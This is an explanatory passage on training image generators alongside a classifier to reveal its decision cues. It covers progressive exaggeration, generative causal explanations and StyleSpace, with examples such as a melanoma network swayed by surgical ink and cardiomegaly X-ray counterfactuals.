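# Training image generators with a classifier so that their latent coordinates show its decision cues

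## Decision cues, counterfactual images and the latent space of a generator

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each of several categories, such as cat and dog or benign and malignant. Its developers choose the training images and labels, but not the features the network uses to tell the categories apart. One way to identify these features is to train a second network, an image generator, together with the classifier, so that single numbers inside the generator control the features on which the classifier's output depends. Changing one of these numbers redraws the image with, say, a darker or larger lesion, and the classifier's score on the new image shows how much that feature affects its output. Researchers developed the main versions of the technique between 2019 and 2022, under the names progressive exaggeration,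 generative causal explanations, DISSECT and StylEx.

A decision cue is a visual feature that changes the classifier's output when it is altered in the image, whether or not it bears on the true label. For a melanoma classifier, a jagged border is a decision cue if the score rises with the jaggedness, and a ruler beside the lesion is one if its presence raises the score. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced StylEx, likewise aims to explain what a classifier has learned, including any bias from its training set, rather than what makes the label true.

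### A melanoma classifier and surgical ink

Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), each with and without ink. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly identifies, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than in the uncropped photographs without ink. Perhaps the surrounding skin affected the score even without ink, or perhaps cropping helped only because the lesion filled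 more of the frame.

Ink also raised the score of the melanomas, and the network detected all 23 of them instead of 22. An ordinary accuracy test can therefore miss the problem. If a hospital had built its test set from these photographs, using the inked version of every melanoma and the clean version of every benign mole, the network would have classified 113 of the 130 lesions correctly, one more than on the clean photographs. If the benign moles had been inked and the melanomas clean, it would have classified 71 correctly.

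Test images are more likely to share the training images' biases than to lack them, because developers usually set test images aside from the same collection. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was especially common in the melanoma images used for training. If so, the same marking habit would also have affected test images from that collection. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment of prostate biopsies* (2025), a study protocol for a grading system, states the general rule that a bias shared by the training and validation data makes the results look too good. It adds that a model relying on the bias does badly where the bias is absent.

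Ink is not the only possible cue. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), networks given images of only the healthy skin around a lesion did better than networks given maps of the features dermatologists look for. Something in the skin or in the way clinics took the pictures carried enough information to separate benign from malignant lesions, but the accuracy figures did not show what it was.

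One could split the test images by ink and compare the two halves, but only if somebody has already thought of ink and labelled it. For *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), researchers labelled seven kinds of visual artifact by hand in parts of two skin-image collections. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues note in *DermArtifactDB* (2026) that the widely used public collections ISIC-2019, PH2 and Derm7pt came without such labels. They have now supplied them for 20,211 images, also covering seven artifacts, including ink, hair and ruler markings. With these labels one can check whether a classifier relies on the listed artifacts, but not whether it relies on others.

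### Heatmaps, counterfactual images and adversarial examples

The usual first tool for examining a decision is the heatmap, which colours each region of an image according to how strongly it contributed to the classifier's score. Heatmaps worked well for the inked photographs, where Winkler and colleagues used them to find that the blue markings were associated with the false alarms. But ink is an easy case, because it occupies a separate region of the image and anyone can recognise it.

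If a heatmap highlights a skin lesion, the classifier might be responding to the lesion's diameter, colour, texture or ragged edge, and the heatmap could look much the same in every case. It cannot show whether the lesion would have to be larger or smaller, or paler or darker, for the score to change. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with a melanoma classifier, and adds that looking up similar malignant lesions in a database does not help much either. Those lesions belong to other patients and may be on another part of the body or on skin of another tone, so they do not show what this patient's mole would have to look like for the classifier to call it malignant. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) argues that this limitation of heatmaps matters a good deal in medical images, where the relevant information is often texture and structure.

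A counterfactual image is an altered version of an input image, made to show what would change the classifier's output. The explanation has the form "had the image been x̃ instead of x, the output would have been ỹ instead of y". In an example from *Explaining in Style*, a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, but the probability of "cat" would drop by 10% if the pupils were larger. This explanation gives a feature, a direction and an amount, none of which a coloured patch over the eyes can show.

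To be useful, a counterfactual image must not only change the classifier's output but also differ from the original in something a person can see and put into words, and in as little else as possible. An adversarial example is an image with small changes computed to push the classifier to a wrong class. These changes usually mean nothing to a human viewer, so they show that the classifier is fragile but not which visible feature it uses. Replacing the cat with a photograph of some dog also changes the output, but everything else in the picture changes too, so the viewer cannot tell which difference mattered.

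The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a counterfactual image of a benign mole shows it larger and darker, with a smear of violet ink beside it, and the classifier now labels it melanoma, a viewer can't tell whether the ink changed the decision. Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that when a classifier uses surgical markings as well as legitimate features, a single counterfactual may fail to reveal its use of the markings, whereas several distinct ones, each changing a different thing, can separate the markings from the other features. Producing these requires a way to change one feature of an image while keeping the rest fixed, and image generators are used for this.

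### How a generator produces an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either real or generated, and scores how real it looks. Training adjusts the discriminator so that its scores separate real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. If training succeeds, the generated images resemble the real ones.

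The generator produces each image from a list of numbers called a latent code. Each number is a coordinate, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Small changes to the code generally produce small changes in the image, so one can change a single coordinate gradually while holding the others fixed and see how the image changes.

A GAN on its own produces images of lesions that no patient has. Explaining a decision about an actual photograph requires a latent code for that photograph, which comes from an encoder, another network that maps images to codes. The generator turns this code into a reconstruction of the photograph, and training penalises differences between the two, both pixel by pixel and with a measure of how alike they look. All later alterations start from the reconstruction, so if it has lost the ink, changing its coordinates will not show the effect of removing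 the ink.

### StyleSpace

StyleGAN2, a GAN architecture from 2020, has several latent spaces, each computed from the one before. The generator starts from a random vector z, and a small network turns z into a second vector, w, which has 512 coordinates. The space of these w vectors is called W. A separate affine map for each layer of the generator then computes that layer's style vector, s = Aw + b, where training sets the matrix A and the constant vector b.

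Each number in a style vector belongs to one channel of its layer. A channel holds a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where a pattern occurs in the emerging image, and the style value sets how strongly that channel affects the next steps of generation. The layers work at increasing resolution, from 4 by 4 up to the full image. For a generator of images 1024 pixels wide, the affine maps turn the 512 numbers in w into 9,088 style values, and the space of all these values is StyleSpace. According to the supplement by Wu and colleagues, 6,048 of the values control feature maps. The other 3,040 control the steps that convert feature maps into colours, and changing them at random altered only colour.

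In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) compared these spaces to find the least entangled. A coordinate is entangled when moving it changes several attributes at once, such as hair colour and age. They generated a large bank of face images, used trained classifiers to record 31 attributes in each, and measured the extent to which each latent coordinate was related to only one attribute. Their disentanglement score, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for StyleSpace.

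This is because every coordinate of w enters the affine maps of every layer, so moving one shifts style values throughout the generator. W+, a variant of W that gives each layer its own w vector, scored 0.54 in a separate test, against 0.63 for StyleSpace. Moving a W+ coordinate still changes a whole layer, while moving a style value changes a single feature map.

Even in a less entangled space, some attributes have no coordinate to themselves. Of 26 facial attributes that Wu and colleagues examined, 16 had at least one style coordinate that controlled them more or less alone, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair. The other ten tended to be attributes that occur together with others in the training photographs, as bags under the eyes do with eye size and high cheekbones do with smiling. No single coordinate made a face young, although wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had their own.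 In the face model, 30.9% of the feature-map coordinates acted mainly on one region of the image, compared with 7.8% in a model of bedrooms, so the separation found in faces may not carry over to images of skin or retinas.

The classifiers used to measure the attributes are entangled too. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could fail to detect lipstick on a man who was plainly wearing it. They therefore compared image-editing methods by the change in the logit, which is the classifier's raw score for a class before a fixed formula turns it into a probability, rather than by the classifier's final decision. With two classes, raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998, so the logit still shows a change when the probability barely moves. By this measure, edits to single style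 coordinates disturbed other attributes less than two rival methods did, for the three attributes compared (gender, grey hair and lipstick).

### What a generator can leave out

Even a good StyleGAN2 trained on skin photographs may not have learned to generate the cues a melanoma classifier uses, because the classifier played no part in its training. Moving its style coordinates one at a time and noting which of them shift the melanoma score may therefore miss some cues. Wu and colleagues looked for coordinates that matched attributes they could already name, but someone auditing a classifier often has no name for the cue.

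The usual measure of a generator's quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), would not reveal the omission. FID compares the features that Inception, a standard recognition network, extracts from a set of real images and a set of generated images. It equals ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two sets' features and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances. A low value means that the two sets are alike overall, which they can be even if the generated set lacks some rare or faint detail.

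A more targeted check is to run the classifier on an image and on its reconstruction and compare the two outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions P and Q differ. It is the sum over all classes of p·ln(p/q), which is zero when the two agree and grows as P gives more probability to classes to which Q gives little. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for melanoma and 0.1 for benign, and gives the reconstruction 0.6 and 0.4. With the reconstruction's output as P and the photograph's as Q, the divergence is about 0.31, even if a person can hardly tell the pictures apart.

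Such omissions do occur. Before their detailed search, Wu and colleagues had to discard nine of 40 facial attributes, including baldness, moustaches and pale skin, because the generated faces did not represent them well. That generator would have been poorly suited to explaining a classifier that relied on moustaches. *Explaining in Style* raises the same concern about medicine, where a GAN trained on retinal photographs may not reproduce the signs of disease that a classifier detects.

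A generator can learn what is common in its training images without learning what the classifier uses. For example, Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found surgical ink in only 3 of the 200 images in PH2. A generator trained on that collection could leave ink out altogether and still match the 197 images without it, so the discriminator would penalize it little. None of the generator's style coordinates would then control ink, however strongly the classifier responded to it.

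## Progressive exaggeration, which ties one control to the classifier's output

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) ran each generated image through the classifier during training and penalised the generator when the classifier's output differed from the one they had requested.

Their system takes a photograph and a desired classifier output, and returns an altered version that should receive that output. Requesting higher and higher probabilities of "smiling" produces a series of pictures of the same person, each with more of whatever raises the classifier's score. Singla and colleagues compare the desired output to a tuning knob that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary.

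The classifier stays fixed during training. The method needs only the classifier's output and the gradient of that output, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It therefore works on any classifier whose gradient can be computed, without access to the internal layers.

### How the requested output enters the image

Let x be the photograph, f(x) the probability that the classifier gives it, and c the requested probability. (The 2019 paper writes c as f(x) + δ, where δ is the desired change.) The system first converts c into a level, k(c). With ten levels, level 1 covers probabilities from 0 up to 0.1, level 2 from 0.1 up to 0.2, and so on. An encoder E turns the photograph into a latent code, and the generator G combines this code with the level:

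x_c = G(E(x), k(c))

The level determines how each block of the generator rescales its feature maps, so the same code produces a different image at each level. StylEx also feeds the classifier's output to its generator, but it searches the style coordinates for explanations.

The discriminator receives a level along with the image, and scores how well the two fit together as well as how real the image looks:

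D(x, k) = ψ(φ(x)) + Σ_{i<k} v_i · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator extracts from the image, and ψ turns them into a score for realism. Each v_i is a list of learned weights, and the product v_i · φ(x) scores whether the image belongs above level i. The score for level 8 is the sum of the first seven products, and the score for level 7 is the sum of the first six. Neighbouring levels thus share most of their terms, which builds the order of the levels into the discriminator. If it learned each level separately, it would treat levels 7 and 8 as no more alike than levels 1 and 8.

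### The losses

Training the discriminator minimises

mean of max(0, 1 − D(x, k(f(x)))) over real images + mean of max(0, 1 + D(x_c, k(c))) over generated images

and training the encoder and generator minimises the mean of −D(x_c, k(c)). The level paired with a real photograph is the one that contains the classifier's own output for it. An image generated on a request for 0.85 must therefore look like the real images that the classifier scores between 0.8 and 0.9. This loss keeps the altered images realistic, but it also rewards features that merely tend to accompany high scores in the training images, whether or not the classifier responds to them.

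Resembling high-scoring images does not guarantee a high score. A second loss therefore compares the requested output with the one the classifier gives, using the KL divergence:

KL(c ‖ f(x_c))

Suppose the requested classifier output is 0.9. The divergence is about 0.12 if the classifier gives the altered image 0.7, and about 0.55 if it gives 0.4. The gradient of the classifier's output shows how the pixels would have to change to reduce the divergence, and training adjusts the encoder and generator accordingly.

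So far the generator could meet every request by drawing a different person at each level. Two further losses tie the result to the input:

L_rec = ‖x − G(E(x), k(f(x)))‖₁

L_cyc = ‖x − G(E(x_c), k(f(x)))‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, applies when the requested level is the one the photograph already has, so the output should equal the input. The cycle loss, L_cyc, compares the photograph with the image produced by passing the altered image back through the encoder and requesting the original level. If the altered image has lost information needed to restore the original face, the restored image will differ from the photograph and the loss will be high.

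In the main experiments, the realism and KL losses each had a weight of 1, and the two pixel losses had a weight of 100. Singla and colleagues also varied these weights for a classifier that separates young from old faces, and used a face-recognition network to check whether the altered face still showed the same person. No faces passed with the pixel losses switched off, 5.5% passed with a weight of 1, 88.8% with 10, and 72.2% with 100. The method needs these losses, but a larger weight does not always preserve the person better.

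### One X-ray at five requested probabilities

Suppose a trained system with ten levels receives a chest X-ray, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.32 for cardiomegaly, an abnormal enlargement of the heart. The encoder computes the latent code once. The generator runs five times on this code, with requested probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which correspond to levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

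The original output, 0.32, also lies in level 4, so the second image is a reconstruction and should look like the original. The heart might be slightly narrower in the first image and increasingly wide in the last three. A viewer should compare the other four images with this reconstruction rather than the original X-ray, because the reconstruction probably lacks the same details they do.

One then runs the classifier on each image. If the outputs are 0.12, 0.31, 0.52, 0.69 and 0.88, the images show changes that affect the classifier's output. If the last image scores only 0.6, it is not an example of what the classifier scores at 0.9, even though 0.9 was requested. The step from 0.7 to 0.9 may also need a larger visible change than the step from 0.5 to 0.7, because it raises the logit by 1.35 instead of 0.85.

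The probability scale is also a problem when the classifier is badly calibrated, for example when it gives a probability of 0.9 to images of which only 60% show the disease. Many different alterations to an image can produce a requested probability. According to *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022), poor calibration makes it more likely that some of these alterations are irrelevant.

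### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

Singla and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and on CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,000 patients. They shrank all images to 128 by 128 pixels and explained separate classifiers for smiling, youth and cardiomegaly.

The paper plots the classifier's outputs against the requested values. The outputs rose with the requests and covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The match was almost perfect for young and old faces, and looser for smiling and cardiomegaly. The paper does not report the average error, so one cannot say how far a typical output was from its requested value.

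Progressive exaggeration scored better on image quality than xGEM, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder for a code that changes the classifier's decision. Variational autoencoders, a different kind of generator, tend to produce blurred images. Progressive exaggeration's FID, for which lower is better, was 35.8 against xGEM's 106.3 for smiling, 53.4 against 117.9 for youth and 58.1 against 326.3 for cardiomegaly. Later methods have improved on these results. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) reports an FID 6.3 points lower than progressive exaggeration's for smiling and 19.6 points lower for youth. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports roughly tenfold and eightfold improvements over earlier methods on the same two attributes.

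Counterfactuals that barely differ from their originals score well on FID when the comparison set contains those originals. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) corrects for this weakness by splitting the images in two, altering one half and computing the FID between the altered half and the untouched half.

The altered image should still show the same person. The face-recognition network matched 85.3% of the faces altered for smiling and 72.2% of those altered for age to their originals, but none of xGEM's. The lower figure for age is expected because ageing affects the whole face. Preserving identity was harder with X-rays. Judged by the encoder's latent codes, only 27.9% of the altered X-rays were closer to their own original than to every altered X-ray of someone else. The generator kept the size and shape of the lungs but often lost the anatomy of the breast and the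 shape of the collarbones.

To check whether the cardiomegaly images changed as the disease would suggest, Singla and colleagues outlined the heart with a segmentation network. Its average size grew with the requested probability. The training losses include no term for the heart, so this is decent evidence that the classifier's output depends on heart size or on something that grows along with it.

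Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, also judged the images, and the majority of eight votes decided each answer. Given two images from opposite ends of a series, they correctly picked the younger face in 94% of cases and the one smiling more in 89.5%. When the two images could be closer together, these figures fell to 73% for age and 66% for smiling. Asked which of four attributes was changing, workers recognised a smile in 99% of cases, a beard in 87%, age in 72% and a fringe in 50%. A change can therefore be large enough to change the classifier's output and still be hard for a person to identify, even from a list of four.

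### A smile classifier confounded with gender

Singla and colleagues then planted a cue by training a smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling face was male. They trained another on a set balanced by gender. If the first classifier had learned to use gender, the altered images should change gender along with the smile. They checked this with a separate gender classifier, which they assumed to be perfect.

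When the request was for no smile, 35% of the biased classifier's images changed gender, compared with 8% for the balanced one, and 82% of the resulting faces counted as female. When the request was for a smile, only 12% changed gender, compared with 7%. The planted cue was therefore much fainter when adding a smile than when removing one, although the biased training set linked smiling with men. Singla and colleagues also note that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias, so if the generator learned from the same photographs, part of the change in gender could come from the generator rather than the classifier.

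Human viewers mostly missed the gender cue. Workers saw series for 200 photographs from each classifier and chose either "smile" or "smile and gender" to describe what was changing. They chose "smile and gender" 12.5% of the time for the biased classifier and never for the balanced one. The paper reports 93.75% accuracy on this task because it counts "smile" as the right answer for both classifiers, but for someone looking for bias, the 87.5% of "smile" answers for the biased classifier are failures.

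The task was also easier than the one an auditor would face, because one of the two options named the cue. Singla and colleagues found the difference much easier to see when the two classifiers' series were side by side, and they acknowledge that in practice there would be no unbiased classifier to compare with.

### Preserving anatomy and pacemakers in X-rays

If a pacemaker vanishes from an X-ray, a radiologist may conclude that the image now shows another patient, or that the pacemaker affected the decision. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, tried to prevent such losses. They used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, and a classifier that gives probabilities for 14 findings. They trained a separate system for each of three of these findings: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid in the lungs).

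The experiments used ten levels and images 256 pixels wide. More levels would have made the series smoother, but each training batch must include images from every level, and GPU memory limits the batch size.

The main addition is a new reconstruction loss that also applies to the cycle back to the original:

L_rec(x, x′) = Σ_j [S_j(x) ⊙ ‖x − x′‖₁ / Σ S_j(x)] + KL(O(x) ‖ O(x′))

In the first part, a segmentation network S marks the heart, the lungs and the background. The loss averages the pixel differences within each region j and then adds the averages, so the same average error counts equally in small and large regions. In the second part, an object detector O finds devices such as pacemakers in the original and gives the probability that each is present. It then checks the same places in the reconstruction, and the divergence grows if a device has disappeared.

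With this loss, a detector still found pacemakers in 52% of the altered images, compared with 40% under the plain pixel loss. For other hardware, the figures were 63% and 32%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so these numbers are rough, but many altered images still seem to have lost the device.

Pacemakers often disappeared from the counterfactual images, so Singla and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on them. They took X-rays of 300 patients with pacemakers whom the classifier had judged to have cardiomegaly, erased the device and filled the gap from its surroundings. The classifier's output changed by 0.03 on average, so the pacemaker was not an important cue for cardiomegaly.

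The altered X-rays usually did change the classifier's output. Starting from images with a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, the researchers requested the opposite extreme and counted a success when the output moved by more than 0.8. This happened in 91% of cases for cardiomegaly, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for edema. Without the loss that compares requested and achieved outputs, the success rate fell to between 43% and 45%. The rate was also low, between 43% and 57%, for CycleGAN, which learns to translate images between two sets, here low-scoring and high-scoring X-rays. CycleGAN uses the classifier only to sort the training images, so its training doesn't check whether a translated image changes the output. Its images were more realistic, however. The FID, where lower is better, was 1.3 to 4.3 times as high for progressive exaggeration as for CycleGAN.

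### Heart width and the edge of the lung

Clinicians diagnose cardiomegaly partly from the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 is the usual sign of the disease. Singla and colleagues measured this ratio before and after altering the X-rays. In X-rays that the classifier scored high for cardiomegaly, the mean ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.42 when they requested a low output. In X-rays that it scored low, the mean rose only from 0.46 to 0.50 when they requested a high one.

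The fluid in a pleural effusion blunts the costophrenic recess, the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. A detector scored how healthy this corner looked. The mean score fell from 0.69 to 0.56 in images altered towards a positive decision and rose from 0.42 to 0.61 in images altered towards a negative one.

The paper concludes that the classifier uses clinically relevant information, and all four changes go in the expected direction. But the generator changed the whole image at once, so these measurements cannot show how much of the change in output came from the heart or the recess. The cardiomegaly result is especially open to doubt because the altered X-rays scored above 0.8 with a mean ratio of only 0.50, while real X-rays in the same range had a mean of 0.56. Perhaps a small widening is enough to change the decision, as Singla and colleagues suggest, or perhaps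 something else in the altered images helped raise the score.

### The study with radiology residents

Twelve diagnostic radiology residents, each with at least a year in the programme, took an online survey. They looked at six X-rays, two each with high, medium and low scores for cardiomegaly. For each X-ray, they first made their own diagnosis and saw the classifier's decision without an explanation. They then saw a heatmap, a CycleGAN video that alternated between two images, and a progressive exaggeration video, in random order. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the mean ratings.

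| Explanation | "I understand how the AI system made the assessment" | Changes relate to cardiomegaly | Images look like chest X-rays | Images look like the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | – | – | – |
| Heatmap | 3.31 | – | – | – |
| CycleGAN | 3.24 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Progressive exaggeration | 3.72 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.14 |

Only progressive exaggeration improved understanding significantly over no explanation (p = 0.018). Its advantage over the heatmap and over CycleGAN was not statistically significant. In written comments, residents complained that the heatmaps covered parts of the heart but not its border, which they would need to see to judge the heart's width. They found CycleGAN's images realistic but often saw no change in them.

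Residents chose progressive exaggeration as the most helpful explanation in 57% of responses, according to the paper's text. The paper's table gives it a mean helpfulness of 0.24, which does not fit that percentage, though it ranks first in both.

The study is small, and its analysis of understanding treats the 72 ratings of each explanation as independent, although they came from only twelve people. The study also measured whether residents felt they understood the classifier, not whether they could predict its decisions or find a flaw in it. A resident can feel they understand a classifier without being able to do either. In 23 of the responses given without any explanation, residents based their understanding on agreeing with the decision or on assuming that the system reasoned as they did. A more recent medical method has not had even this kind of test, since *Generating Medical Image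 Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work the question of whether clinicians consider its images useful for auditing.

In 17 responses to the progressive exaggeration videos, residents mentioned changes unrelated to cardiomegaly, such as in the density or brightness of the image. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier may use these as shortcuts, but say that confirming this would take a deeper analysis. CycleGAN drew the same number of such comments, although its training uses the classifier only to sort the images. Some of the changes may therefore reflect general differences between high-scoring and low-scoring X-rays rather than what the classifier responds to.

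### One control for every cue

The residents could not settle the question themselves because the video had only one control, which changed the heart's width and the brightness together. The workers who looked at smiling faces had the same difficulty with gender.

The loss causes this difficulty. Suppose a melanoma classifier gives a mole a logit of −2, a probability of 0.12, and the generator is asked for 0.88, a logit of 2. Suppose also that darkening the mole and adding ink can each raise the logit by up to 4, and that their effects add. Then the generator can darken the mole fully, add a full smear of ink, or do half of each. All three images give the requested output, so their KL loss is zero. The other losses determine which one the generator produces, and the result can depend, for example, on how often ink appears in the real high-scoring images.

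If the generator partly changes both the mole and the ink, the viewer again cannot separate the two cues. If it only darkens the mole, the viewer sees a clear and correct explanation that leaves out the ink. The second outcome is arguably worse for an audit, because nothing in the images would suggest that a cue is missing, and requesting other probabilities might only make the mole lighter or darker.

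Erasing a single feature, as Singla and colleagues did with the pacemakers, again helps only with cues that someone already suspects. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that progressive exaggeration finds only one pathway to a different decision. They built a variant, EPE-mod, to compare with DISSECT. Its generator takes a second input that selects one of several pathways.

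## Training several separate cues into the latent code

The extra input in EPE-mod lets the generator alter an image in several ways, but none of the losses requires those ways to differ. If two pathways each darkened a mole and added ink to it, every loss could be as low as if one pathway darkened the mole and the other added the ink. Two other methods build separation into the training. Generative causal explanations separate the coordinates that affect the classifier from those that do not, and DISSECT tries to separate the cues from one another. Both require the developer to fix the number of cues before the final training run.

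### Coordinates that should and should not affect the classifier

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) divided the latent code of a variational autoencoder into two parts, α and β. The K coordinates of α should change the classifier's output, while the L coordinates of β should change the image but not the output. For a classifier that sorts objects by colour, α should control the colour and β everything else, such as the shape. β is needed because the generator must also reproduce these other features, which would otherwise end up in α.

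Training looks for the generator g that maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

Y is the class that the classifier assigns, and I(α; Y) measures how strongly α influences it. D measures how closely the generated images, g(α, β), match the real ones, X, and λ sets the weight of this match. Without D, the generator could give α a strong influence by producing images unlike any in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a loan applicant that he would have got the loan with a negative number of late payments.

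I(α; Y) is the mutual information between α and Y, which is the average amount by which knowing α reduces the uncertainty about the class:

I(α; Y) = H(Y) − mean of H(Y | α)

The entropy H is −Σ p·ln p over the classes, and is zero when the class is certain. Suppose a melanoma classifier gives the generated images an average melanoma probability of 0.5, so that H(Y) is 0.693, and α has only two values, one producing pale moles with an average probability of 0.1 and the other producing dark moles with an average of 0.9. The entropy is then 0.325 at each value, and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If α instead controlled the mole's position, which the classifier did not use, the average probability would be 0.5 at every value of α and the mutual information would be zero.

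The mutual information also sets an upper limit on how often one would wrongly predict the classifier's decision from α alone. A high value is therefore some evidence that α includes every major cue, and progressive exaggeration cannot provide such evidence. But this evidence applies only to generated images. If the generator never produces images with ink, the mutual information can be high even though the classifier responds to ink in real photographs.

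### Why the coordinates must be independent

Mutual information normally measures association, not influence. Suppose clinics ink dark moles more often than pale ones, and a classifier responds only to the ink. In the clinics' photographs, a mole's darkness then carries information about the classifier's output, even though darkening a mole would not change it. To measure influence, one has to change the darkness directly while keeping the ink fixed.

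O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a measure called information flow for this. It has the same form as mutual information, but it replaces p(Y | α), the distribution of outputs for images that happen to have a certain α, with p(Y | do(α)), the distribution when someone sets α to that value. If α and β are independent, both groups of images have the same distribution of β, so the two output distributions are equal. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that information flow then equals mutual information.

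A variational autoencoder suits this requirement because it draws each coordinate of a new image independently from a normal distribution. The influence can then be estimated by sampling. In most of the experiments, each training step drew 100 values of α, combined each with 25 values of β, ran the classifier on the 2,500 resulting images and averaged its outputs for each α. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions, because mutual information in general shows only correlation.

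Making the coordinates independent is a problem when cues occur together in the data. If most dark moles have ink on them, a generator with independent coordinates for darkness and ink would draw too many dark moles without ink and too many pale moles with it. The generator would match the data better with one coordinate that changed both, but an auditor could not tell from that coordinate which of the two affected the classifier's output.

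Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) argue in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* that useful concepts are often correlated, as the middle and bottom strokes of the letter E are, and that assuming they are independent can distort the estimate of their influence. Their method gives each concept an on-off switch and accounts for how often the switches are on together in the data when it estimates influence.

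In a comparison on a classifier for the letters A to F, changing one causal coordinate from the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues turned an E into several other letters, so the coordinate had a large effect but explained little. Each switch in the method of Tran and colleagues corresponded to a single stroke. Removing the bottom stroke of an E turned it into an F, removing the middle stroke turned it into a C, and adding a right stroke turned it into a B.

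### Two causal coordinates for the same mixture

Maximizing the mutual information trains α as a whole and does not require each coordinate to control a different cue, even when the cues are uncorrelated. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues demonstrate this by using two causal coordinates to explain a toy classifier that takes two numbers as input and gives a high probability only if both are high.

With a small λ, both coordinates learned to raise the two numbers together, because this changes the output most. With a larger λ, their directions moved apart, because the data in this example vary equally in every direction and two coordinates that do the same thing cannot reproduce that variation. Matching the data therefore separated the coordinates, while the influence term pulled them together. With photographs, separating the classifier's cues would depend on how the data happen to vary.

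O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the method's K, L and λ. It starts with no causal coordinates and adds noncausal ones until the generated images stop getting closer to the data. It then converts these into causal coordinates one at a time, raising λ after each step until the match with the data is nearly as good as before. The search ends when another causal coordinate no longer increases the mutual information. The final number of causal coordinates is how many the classifier's output needs, which may be fewer than the number of cues if one coordinate controls several.

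### Digits, clothes and a replication

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the method on 28-by-28-pixel images. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, their procedure chose one causal coordinate (α) and seven noncausal ones (β). Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits. Changing β altered features such as slant and stroke thickness without changing the classifier's output.

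They also used two causal and four noncausal coordinates to explain a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats. To check the split, they replaced one coordinate of each image's code with a random value and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a causal coordinate and hardly at all when they replaced a noncausal one. This is good evidence that the causal coordinates, α, contain what the classifier uses in these images, but it does not show that the two coordinates control different cues or that a person could name them.

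Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, repeated the experiments as a course project at the University of Amsterdam. The published code did not run at first, so they wrote their own. They reproduced the main results, then extended the accuracy test to the digits and found the same split between causal and noncausal coordinates.

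Their images also show that one coordinate can produce more than one kind of change. For a classifier of 1s, 4s and 9s, increasing a single causal coordinate closed the top of a 4 to make a 9, and then turned the 9 into a 1. A viewer would have to describe these two changes to the digit's shape separately.

The procedure for choosing K, L and λ was harder to reproduce, because the code did not include it and the paper does not define when a value has reached a "plateau". Using their own definitions, Verhoeven and colleagues got one causal and nine noncausal coordinates for the 3s and 8s, and a λ of 0.001 instead of 0.05. The explanations looked much the same, so the exact values did not matter much, at least for this simple task.

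Training the explainer for 3s and 8s took 34 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for the same autoencoder without the influence term and just over 1 minute for the classifier. Across the three image tasks, the influence term made training take 4.7 to 6.4 times as long, mainly because it added about 2,000 images to each step. An attempt to extend the method to a text classifier failed. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the method, as implemented, will probably work only for small datasets and simple classifiers.

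### DISSECT's generator

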